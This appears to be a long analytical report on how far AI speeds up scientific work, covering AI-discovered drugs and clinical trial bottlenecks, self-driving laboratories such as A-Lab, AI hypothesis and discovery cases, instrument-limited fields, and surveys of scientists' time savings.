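IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, and only eight had completed a later phase. Other trackers list more than 173 because they use broader definitions. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so every claim about the "first approval" depends on the definition of "AI-discovered."

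If new uses for existing drugs count, the first approval of an AI-discovered treatment came years ago. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA allowed its emergency use against Covid-19 that November and fully approved it for hospital patients in 2022. Chemists had designed the molecule long before AI identified this use, and doctors already knew a good deal about its safety.

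The table shows how much the role of AI varies among prominent examples.

| Drug | Disease | Position in late 2026 | Contribution of AI or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Past a small Phase 2 trial | Chose the target and designed the molecule |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Under FDA review | Physics-based simulation helped design the molecule |
| Intismeran | Melanoma | Phase 3 trial met its goals | Chooses which mutations to target in each patient |
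| VRG50635 | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Failed in an early trial | Identified the candidate |

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the clearest test of using AI throughout drug discovery. After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, doctors in China gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients with pulmonary fibrosis for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, three on different doses and one on placebo, so each had about 18 patients. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the disease gets worse. That volume rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

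The difference of nearly 119 mL would matter if real, because existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But the trial had so few patients that the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, and 12 weeks is short when the main approval trials for this disease have usually lasted 52. IntuitionLabs reports that a 320-patient trial has been registered.

Zasocitinib has gone much further. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA expects to decide whether to approve the drug in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2.

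AI contributed much less to this success. The software company Schrödinger, which worked on the molecule with Nimbus, describes the process in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*. The partners began in 2016 by targeting the site where the protein does its chemical work. They listed 4,000 possible molecules, used simulations to pick 46 worth making, and found in the laboratory that nine met their requirements. Then scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb, the maker of Sotyktu, confirmed that a different site on the protein allowed a more selective drug. The partners switched to that site, searched 2.4 million purchasable compounds by computer, and had a candidate within two years.

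This was physics-based simulation rather than a trained model, but Takeda, which bought the programme in 2023, credits AI. Its programme head, Graham Heap, told Dermatology Times that AI can "massively increase the throughput" of compounds that researchers design and screen. Either way, computing helped to choose the molecule, but laboratory work elsewhere had identified the target. The programme will have taken about 11 years from its start to the FDA's decision.

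Intismeran, from Moderna and Merck, uses AI in a third way. An algorithm picks mutations in a patient's tumour, and Moderna makes a treatment that trains the immune system to attack cells carrying them. Patients take it with an existing cancer drug. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but point out that the AI makes decisions for individual patients and does not speed up drug development generally.

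Santoro (2026) describes 2026 as the first year a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase 3. Many others have dropped out of development. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts Verge Genomics's VRG50635 among the high-profile setbacks. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, shelved three drugs in May 2025 to cut costs after a merger. Failures are normal in this industry, so these setbacks are not evidence that AI drugs do worse than others.

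### Success rates by phase

*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises the most quoted success rates, which come from a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis. AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 trials 80–90% of the time, well above the historical rate, and Phase 2 trials about 40% of the time, which is typical.

Only 24 drugs had finished Phase 1, and only ten had finished Phase 2. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, so AI could be making drugs much more or much less likely to succeed in Phase 2. The Phase 1 result is more certain, since 21 successes out of 24 imply a rate of at least 68%. But AI may not be the reason for that high rate, because AI companies often work on targets that other drugs have already shown to be fairly safe to block. A drug also counts as passing if its company continues developing it, and a young company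 with only one product has strong reasons to continue.

Pearlman, a drug-discovery scientist, takes the figures to mean that AI can design molecules the body tolerates well but cannot identify which targets matter in a disease. This fits what each phase tests and is a reasonable guess until more drugs finish Phase 2. But he goes too far in concluding that the obstacle "hasn't moved at all". If the Phase 1 gain is real and Phase 2 success stays the same, the share of drugs that win approval after entering trials rises from 12% to 18%, provided someone pays for the extra Phase 2 trials.

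### More candidates and the queue for trials

Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who describes himself as a believer in AI, discussed the supply of those trials in an October 2026 essay. He expects AI to make the industry's productivity worse for three to five years before it improves, according to Pearlman. AI now lets small teams design molecules that once required a large company's research staff. Because the models work best on familiar biology, these teams concentrate on the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. These programmes compete for animal-testing facilities, manufacturing capacity and patients.

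Suppose clinics can start a fixed 54 Phase 2 trials a year, and AI raises the number of drugs that become ready for Phase 2 each year from 54 to 80. The queue grows by 26 drugs a year. After three years, 78 drugs are waiting, and a new arrival has to wait almost a year and a half, which is half the time AI saved in design in the earlier example.

Drug developers often pursue the same targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) finds that a quarter of about 13,600 pairings of drugs and targets in development involve just 37 targets, or roughly 92 drugs each. Companies tested around 100 new targets a year before the pandemic, but only 30 in 2024. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while the FDA still approves about 50 a year.

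None of this shows that AI is to blame. Pearlman acknowledges that crowding is as old as the modern industry, and L.E.K. attributes the fall in new targets to cautious investors. Approvals also trail the pipeline by many years, and Formation Bio has a commercial interest in the argument because its business is running trials faster. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that well before AI began adding drug candidates, the industry already had more than it could test.

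Crowding can help patients too, since the best of 100 similar drugs may be better than the only one. Companies do not have to test drugs in the order they arrive, so a long queue is useful to those that can tell which drugs in it will work.

### Better prediction of which drugs work

How much a longer list helps depends on *predictive validity*, which is how well results in a model, such as a mouse or a dish of cells, match results in patients. Suppose a company tests *N* drugs in a model and takes the best one into trials. If the model's scores and the drugs' true quality both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ, then

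expected quality of the chosen drug = ρ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average score of the best of *N* drugs, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 2.5 for 100 drugs and 3.2 for 1,000. With ρ at 0.5, the expected quality of the chosen drug is 1.25 when choosing from 100 drugs and 1.62 when choosing from 1,000. A moderately better model, with ρ at 0.65, gives 1.63 from only 100 drugs, about the same as choosing from ten times as many with the weaker model.

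Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, has argued for years that predictive validity is the main determinant of the industry's productivity. He coined the name Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) for the rising cost of each approved drug, which OpenAI puts at about 80-fold since 1950, after inflation. *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* argues that training AI on data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster.

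Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older people, has a good animal model. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they respond to drugs in much the same way. According to Teslo, osteoporosis drugs pass Phase 3 trials 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. The rat model is probably not the only reason for this gap, but the gap is strong evidence that success rates can rise a long way.

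AI could in principle provide such a model for other diseases, but suitable data are hard to get. Unlike the protein structures behind AlphaFold, drug data come from different cells, doses and laboratories, and the same experiment can give different answers in two places. Shaywitz and his co-authors call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor's reply, accepts that the rising cost of trials is the main cause of Eroom's law, but expects AI to produce more and better medicines anyway. The ten Phase 2 results above are almost the only direct evidence on this forecast so far.

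### How long patients have to wait in a trial

Even with perfect predictions, researchers would still have to run the trials. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that trials could take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that this confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Researchers still have to get permission, set up trial sites at hospitals, find patients and follow them until the effect appears.

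Osteoporosis is also Teslo's main example here. Fractures are rare even in people with weak bones, so a Phase 3 trial usually enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development, despite an excellent rat model of the disease.

The example supports Teslo's claim about trials better than the claim that regulation and operations determine the pace. These trials are slow mostly because researchers must wait for enough participants to have fractures. Enrolling more people would shorten the wait, since 40,000 people followed for one year have about as many fractures as 10,000 followed for four. But the larger trial would cost much more, and a drug also needs time to strengthen bone.

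In other diseases, administrative work takes up far more of the time. Nimbus announced zasocitinib's Phase 2b results in November 2022, and AJMC (2025) reported its Phase 3 results in December 2025, 37 months later. The main comparisons came after 16 weeks of treatment, about a tenth of that period. Even the year of safety data that regulators usually want for a long-term medicine would take up only a third of it. The rest went on selling the programme to Takeda, planning the trials, setting up hospital sites, recruiting patients and analysing results. Rentosertib's trial in China similarly took about 17 months from the first dose to the first announced results, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks.

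Clinical Leader's *Part 2. The Comeback* likewise reports that the longest delays in late-phase trials occur during setup and between phases. It estimates that most of the budget pays for coordination.

Better drugs can shorten trials somewhat, so drug quality and trial length are not as separate as Teslo suggests. To detect a difference *d* between two groups when patients' results vary with a standard deviation *s*, a trial needs about 16(s/d)² patients per group. A drug with twice the effect therefore needs a quarter as many. If a company recruits 50 patients a month, reducing a trial from 1,000 patients to 250 cuts recruitment from 20 months to five. But however well a drug works, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Takeda's Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib included nearly that many.

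### Ways to shorten trials

The most direct way to shorten follow-up is to use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Bone density, for instance, changes sooner than the number of fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. Each year cut from the time to market raised investment by an estimated 7–23%. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, but the study suggests that shorter trials speed up a field partly by attracting more research to it.

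A surrogate can also mislead. In a 1990 trial, fluoride made women's spines much denser without clearly reducing spinal fractures, and it increased fractures elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to prove that a surrogate works, usually by combining data from many earlier trials. For bone density this took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. AI can help find promising surrogates and analyse the trials, but it can't make companies share their data.

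Recruitment looks like a better opportunity for AI, because matching patients to trials mostly means reading records. If ten hospitals each find two suitable patients a month, a trial of 1,000 patients takes 50 months to fill, and finding patients twice as fast would save 25 months. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio's attempt to speed up trials with AI. However, measured gains are hard to find. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, but that the work of opening hundreds of sites and enrolling patients will remain.

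*Adaptive trials* change as results come in, for example by dropping a treatment that isn't working. The best evidence for them comes from Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments in 2020, which tested several drugs at once and could add or remove them. It enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. Within about 100 days it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. The trial needed no AI, but it relied on an emergency, hospitals full of eligible patients and an outcome that doctors could measure after 28 days, a combination few diseases offer.

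The evidence that regulatory reform would save time directly is weaker. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. Teslo reports that sites there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States, but the figure comes from informal interviews. The FDA has only 30 days to object to a first human trial, so preparing the application must account for much of the American delay. If the Australian system saved six months, the 13.5-year programme would be 1.04 times faster.

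The indirect gain could be larger, because faster early trials could raise the success rate of later ones. Researchers learn from small early trials how a drug behaves in people, and AI models need those data, which animal studies can't provide. Teslo also points to China, whose companies now account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. Quicker trials probably helped, but funding and scientific training in China also grew over the same years.

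The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that reforms should not treat a model's prediction as evidence that a drug helps patients, and most of these proposals are consistent with that. It recommends that the FDA favour AI tools that produce better evidence and reject those meant to replace it.

If all these measures worked perfectly, the remaining time would still vary greatly between diseases. Suppose choosing a candidate takes 1.5 years, animal tests take one, and the regulator's review takes six months. For a skin disease, where follow-up across all three phases might total 1.5 years, a programme could take 4.5 years instead of 13.5, a speedup of 3. For osteoporosis, with perhaps five years of follow-up and no accepted surrogate, a programme would still take eight years.

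## Laboratories, instruments and fieldwork: measured throughput and case reports

Unlike drug trials, where researchers wait mainly for patients, laboratory experiments in chemistry and biology are often held up because researchers weigh powders, load furnaces and read results only during working hours. Robots can do this work at night and at weekends. A chemist who runs one eight-hour experiment per working day completes five a week. A robot that runs them nonstop completes 21, or 4.2 times as many, even if AI plays no part in choosing them.

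### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a *self-driving laboratory*, robots run the experiments and software chooses each one from the results so far. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out the usual cycle: select an experiment, turn it into instructions for the robots, run it, analyse the data, update the model and repeat. A well-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it tries to make a compound that a computer has predicted to be stable:

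1. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients, by analogy with similar materials. A second model proposes a temperature.
2. A robot weighs and mixes the powders and puts them in a crucible.
3. A robotic arm loads the crucible into one of four furnaces, which heats it for four hours.
4. After the sample cools, another arm takes it to be ground up and scanned with X-rays, which each compound scatters in its own pattern.
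5. Software works out from the pattern which compounds the sample contains, and how much of each.
6. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software uses what it has learned about how the ingredients react to choose a new recipe.

Many other self-driving laboratories adjust the settings for a known product, such as the ingredients and temperature for a solar-cell coating. They mostly use *Bayesian optimisation*, in which a statistical model predicts the result of each untested combination of settings and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The software then tests a combination that looks either very promising or uncertain enough to be informative.

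### The acceleration factor

Researchers measure how well the software chooses with an *acceleration factor*:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by a reference method / experiments needed by the AI-guided method

A self-driving lab's acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, such as a certain efficiency, divided by the number the lab needs to reach the same result. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published factors. They ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust.

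The reference method was usually weak, such as choosing settings at random or working through a grid. Only two of the 33 comparisons involved people, and both gave a factor of 1.3. In one of them, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature in a simulated synthesis, and the algorithm needed 10. A harder test, with ten settings to adjust, compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the algorithm was ahead by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

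Only seven of the 33 speedup factors came from new physical experiments; the rest came from simulations or replays of old data. Even a physical test can overstate the speedup. One laboratory ran 150 evenly spread experiments on tiny light-emitting crystals, then let its algorithm choose the next ones. Within four more experiments, the algorithm beat the best of the 150. The published factor is 37.5 (150 divided by 4), but the algorithm had learned from the first 150 experiments, so the whole search took 154.

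The acceleration factor also doesn't measure turnaround time, because it counts experiments rather than hours. Suppose a random search needs 60 experiments, a guided one needs 10, and each experiment takes a day. If the laboratory can run only one at a time, the guided search finishes in 10 days instead of 60. But random experiments don't depend on each other's results, so a laboratory with 60 workstations could run them all in one day. The guided search would still take 10 days if the software needed each result before choosing the next experiment, so it would use less material but finish nine days later. Researchers at NC State therefore list throughput and optimisation efficiency as separate measures of a self-driving laboratory.

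### A-Lab's 17 days

In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day. The following March, a critique by Leeman et al. (2024) concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, according to Chemistry World. One difficulty in identifying new materials, Helix explains, is that an unfamiliar X-ray pattern can come from either a new material or a mixture of two known ones.

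In January 2026, the A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) in which a manual reanalysis confirmed 36 successes and left four inconclusive. The team also dropped one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data, leaving 36 successes out of 57 targets. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the software, not necessarily new to science. Establishing what the 17 days of experiments had produced took more than two years.

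Thirty of the 36 compounds came from initial recipes based on published work, so most of the successes did not depend on learning from earlier experiments. The other six came from recipes that the software devised after the initial ones had failed. Eleven of the 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow under A-Lab's conditions. The researchers obtained two more of the targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

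No human team tried to make the same 57 compounds, so the record includes A-Lab's throughput but no measured speedup over human researchers. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but gives no measurement to support the figure.

AI can predict new materials much faster than even a fast laboratory can make them. The GNoME database lists up to 2.2 million new stable crystals predicted by AI. At A-Lab's 2023 rate of 57 targets in 17 days, trying to make them all would take about 1,800 years. Many may not be worth attempting, since a review cited in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) found little evidence that the predictions are simultaneously new, credible and useful.

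*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) concludes that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of materials discovery. This is a judgement by specialists rather than a measurement, and there is no good controlled estimate to compare it with, since Toner-Rodgers's study of materials scientists has been disavowed.

### Robotic laboratories in 2025 and 2026

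Newer systems have run far more experiments than A-Lab did. Early in 2026, OpenAI connected an AI agent to the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Scientific American reports that the agent tested more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and made a protein for 40% less than a published benchmark. The method produces proteins without growing living cells, which avoids one of the main fixed delays in biology. The result is therefore weak evidence about experiments that must wait for cells or animals to grow.

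The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells in tiny wells. This helps it look for possible drug targets, but its drugs still have to go through clinical trials. In chemistry, a system called Rainbow used four robotic modules to carry out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, improving their brightness and colour purity at six target colours. These figures measure throughput or quality, not how much sooner a project finished.

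AI also improves the designs that laboratories test. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. A laboratory would need to test about three to five designs to find one that works, instead of seven to ten. As with the ranked fungi, testing fewer designs saves little time if a robot tests hundreds at once.

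More complicated designs succeed less often. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They built nearly 300, of which 16 worked, or about 5%, according to CAS. A mixture of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. For longer genomes, the number of designs that researchers must build and test rises much faster than the computing needed to design them, so laboratory work becomes a larger share of the project.

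### A hypothesis in two days

José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study short stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI can build a viral head to travel in, but not the tail it needs to enter a new cell. Imperial's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports the team's finding that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

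When Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist in 2024, the team had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not yet published the result. According to Google DeepMind, the agent returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first.

If the team's work took eight years, dividing that by Co-Scientist's two days gives a ratio of about 1,500, which overstates the speedup. The eight years include the experiments that proved the answer, which Co-Scientist did not do, and work needed to pose the question, since the team first reported the discovery of cf-PICIs in a 2023 paper. Co-Scientist had access to that paper, which already showed that these elements need tails from viruses, and Penadés has said that all the pieces of the answer were in print. Combining them correctly was still useful. If the team had spent four of the eight years looking for the right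 idea and four proving it, getting the idea in two days would have given a project speedup of about 2.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* explains that the researchers chose a question whose answer they had already confirmed because validating an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades. Some of the other four explanations led to new research in their laboratories.

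In another case, Co-Scientist proposed ideas that nobody had tested. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if two of the five drugs work, three picked at random will include both 30% of the time. The drugs would also have to work in patients.

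### A CRISPR-like system in 21 hours

CRISPR, part of the immune system of many bacteria, consists of a row of repeated DNA sequences and enzymes that cut up the DNA of invading viruses. Biologists have turned it into a gene-editing tool. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found another group of enzymes associated with a row of repeats, in the DNA of viruses. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), one of them spotted the repeats "by eye".

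In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, and finding out could take much longer than the search. Biologists first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but did not show by experiment that they belong to an immune system until 2007. Modern methods and Anthropic's own laboratory should make the work faster this time, but the 21 hours cover only the discovery of a pattern, which will matter to other biologists mainly if it turns out to do something useful or surprising.

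Who found the system first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which they had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic describes its scientists' guidance as only high-level. It also replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

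The dispute affects the estimated speedup as well as the credit. If people guided the agents closely, the 21 hours leave out much of the work. If the Copenhagen team already had the finding, Claude sped up the field only by the time the team still needed to publish it.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow and expensive and often answer only part of the question. An AI agent working in biology therefore gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than one working in mathematics.

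### Fields that wait for instruments or seasons

Some fields cannot get new data until someone builds a large instrument or nature provides the right conditions.

| Field | Time to build or collect data | What AI speeds up | What still takes as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 14 years from approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to its first beam in 2008 | Selecting, reconstructing and analysing collisions | Building accelerators and accumulating rare collisions |
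| Astronomy | About ten years to build the Rubin Observatory in Chile, then a ten-year survey | Sorting images and interpreting signals | Building telescopes and waiting for events in the sky |
| Fusion | 28 years from the 2006 agreement to build the ITER reactor to its planned start of research in 2034 | Controlling plasma and predicting instabilities | Building reactors and testing how parts wear |
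| Ecology | One or more growing seasons; decades for forests | Identifying species in photographs and recordings | Growth, seasons and rare weather |

The LHC's beams cross up to 40 million times a second, which produces far more data than physicists can store. An automatic filter, called the *trigger*, selects collisions that might be interesting within microseconds and discards nearly all the rest. Physicists have put small neural networks into the trigger's chips to catch unusual collisions that simpler rules would miss. They can therefore record more useful collisions without making the machine produce more.

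Better analysis can also reduce some of the wait for data. Random error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as many collisions. An AI method that reduces the error by 29% on the same data therefore has the same effect as doubling the data. If the existing data took three years to collect, the method saves three more years of running the collider. This speeds up the project, but better analysis can't extract information that the detector never recorded, and testing a theory about particles too heavy for the LHC to produce has to wait for another machine. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such facilities take years to build, and that AI agents would have to compete with everyone else for time on them.

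In astronomy, speed matters most when an event fades quickly. A collision between two neutron stars sends out gravitational waves, then light that weakens over hours or days. If a neural network estimates the collision's location in seconds, astronomers can point telescopes there while the light is still bright and make observations they would otherwise miss. But AI can't make these collisions more frequent, and astronomers may wait years for another one close enough to study well.

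Fusion researchers use AI to control experiments. A fusion device holds plasma, a very hot gas, in place with magnets that it has to adjust thousands of times a second. In 2022, researchers showed that a controller trained in a simulator could shape the plasma in a real Swiss device. Better control means fewer failed runs, so researchers learn more from each day on a machine. Better control does little to speed up the construction of the ITER reactor, because companies have to make and fit its huge components to very fine tolerances.

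Ecologists and crop scientists often have to wait for the seasons. According to Tomašev and colleagues, AI has helped breeders predict from DNA which plants will do well, but the breeders must then grow those plants in varied climates over one or more seasons. Suppose the bean scientist has to test her fungi outdoors and can grow one crop a year. If she tests one fungus at a time, her search takes an average of 20 years without AI's ranking and five years with it. Testing many fungi at once across many sites would shorten both searches, but a field trial for drought resistance is useful only if a drought occurs during it.

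### Whether more robots could loosen the limit

Researchers can already pay others to run experiments. Drug companies, for example, use contract laboratories for particular stages of their work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest extending this to AI agents, which would buy physical experiments by sending instructions to a laboratory's software and getting data back. Adaptyv Bio promotes a version for proteins, in which an AI system designs thousands of molecules, sends them to an automated laboratory and learns from the results. Ginkgo has launched a more general service that lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, see an estimated price and have robots run it. It receives a handful of new inquiries a day, so the market is still small.

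Such services could remove a lot of waiting. Suppose a protein test takes two days, after three weeks of booking, shipping and queueing. A service that starts the test at once cuts the total from 23 days to two, a speedup of 11.5. If an experiment on ageing mice takes two years, saving the same three weeks gives a speedup of only 1.03.

The equipment is also expensive. A Ginkgo system that opened at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in December 2025 cost $47 million, according to Scientific American. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories, which would buy only two systems at that price. Smaller systems cost much less. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, one engineer and one microbiologist run a $1 million system for studying the microbes in cows' guts.

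Robots also need people to look after them. At A-Lab, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop work overnight until a graduate student logs in remotely to fix it. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that an AI program at PNNL that translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot still needs expert supervision. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) find that early self-driving laboratories had limited effect partly because each did only a narrow range of work and could not easily connect with other systems. Shared standards would help, but some experiments, such as battery tests with materials that may explode or release poisons, will remain hard to hand over to an AI agent.

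Making experiments cheaper may not shorten the queue to run them if AI agents propose new ones even faster. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to weigh the price of each experiment against what it is likely to reveal, and to run small tests before paying for large ones.

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the startup Lila Sciences, calls major discoveries "intelligence-limited" and doubts that the number of experiments is the main limit on them. He thinks running more experiments may produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Beam has an interest in this argument because Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, but the A-Lab record gives it some support. The robots worked quickly, and much of the difficulty lay in interpreting what they had made. The opposite holds for the CRISPR-like system, where the AI has already found the pattern and biologists now need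 experiments to learn what it does.

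## Surveys and usage logs: what scientists report in each field

Measuring how much AI helps the average chemist or economist requires data from more than a few well-known laboratories. Between September and November 2026, three AI companies published broader studies, each combining a survey of scientists with records of how people use the company's own models. Google's study, by Codreanu and colleagues, was a joint project with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers academic users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers users of Claude. The time savings that scientists report imply speedups of about 1.2 to 1.9 times, far below the speedups of 100 times or more for some single tasks.

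| Study | Usage records | Survey | Estimate of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | 15 million Gemini interactions, from which software picked out the scientific ones | 637 scientists in the US and UK | Hours saved per week |
| Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | 580,186 scientific messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 of those scientists | How much longer the same work would take without AI |
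| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions | 528 scientists | A model of how much more research the same budget could produce |

All three surveys probably reached people who like AI more than most scientists do. Hall notes that Google recruited through online panels, which may favour frequent users. OpenAI's respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then chose to answer questions about it. Anthropic's respondents were already familiar with AI and came mostly from the life and health sciences.

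The companies also sell the products they studied. Liao is a paid contractor at OpenAI, and both co-authors hold positions there. These ties give more reason to doubt the reported savings than the reported problems, because a company gains little by announcing that its customers spend hours correcting its model.

### Seven hours a week

The scientists in Google's survey save just under 7 hours a week on average and spend most of that time on more research. If work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 33 hours, the speedup is 1.21. If scientists still work 40 hours and would have needed 47 to do the same work without AI, the speedup is 1.18.

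Checking AI's answers uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking keeps 5.25 hours, which reduces the speedup from 1.21 to 1.15.

According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. Checking in these fields includes laboratory tests. A biologist would also have to test a colleague's idea this way, so only part of that time is extra work caused by using AI.

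A speedup of 1.2 and the roughly 180-fold speedup that early users claimed for Kosmos could both be true, because the first could describe a whole week's work and the second a single task. If AI instantly did a job that used to take seven hours of a 40-hour week, the week's work would still go only 1.21 times faster. Doing 14 hours of work twice as fast would save the same seven hours, so we can't tell from an average saving which of these happened.

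The speedup of research alone could be larger, because scientists spend much of the week on other work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that in SciNet, a catalogue of scientific tasks used in Anthropic's study, teaching, refereeing and other non-research work takes an estimated 63.4% of researchers' time. That leaves 14.6 hours of a 40-hour week for research. If all seven saved hours came out of those 14.6, research would go 1.9 times faster. This is an extreme case, since scientists also use AI to prepare lectures and answer email.

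### Estimates from OpenAI's users

Respondents to OpenAI's survey estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, on average across eight kinds of research work. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that the estimate was highest for writing research software (2.83) and lowest for managing research (1.35).

These are task speedups, which people usually judge from the hours they work. A biologist asked how long the work would take has little reason to count the weeks when cells are growing, so the average would overstate the project speedup in any field that waits for experiments.

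*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the estimates because he thinks people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse. In METR's first trial, software developers estimated their speedup at 1.25 when the measured figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce OpenAI's 1.9 to about 1.3 and Google's 1.2 to about 0.8, which is a slowdown. Nobody has measured whether scientists using current models make the same mistake.

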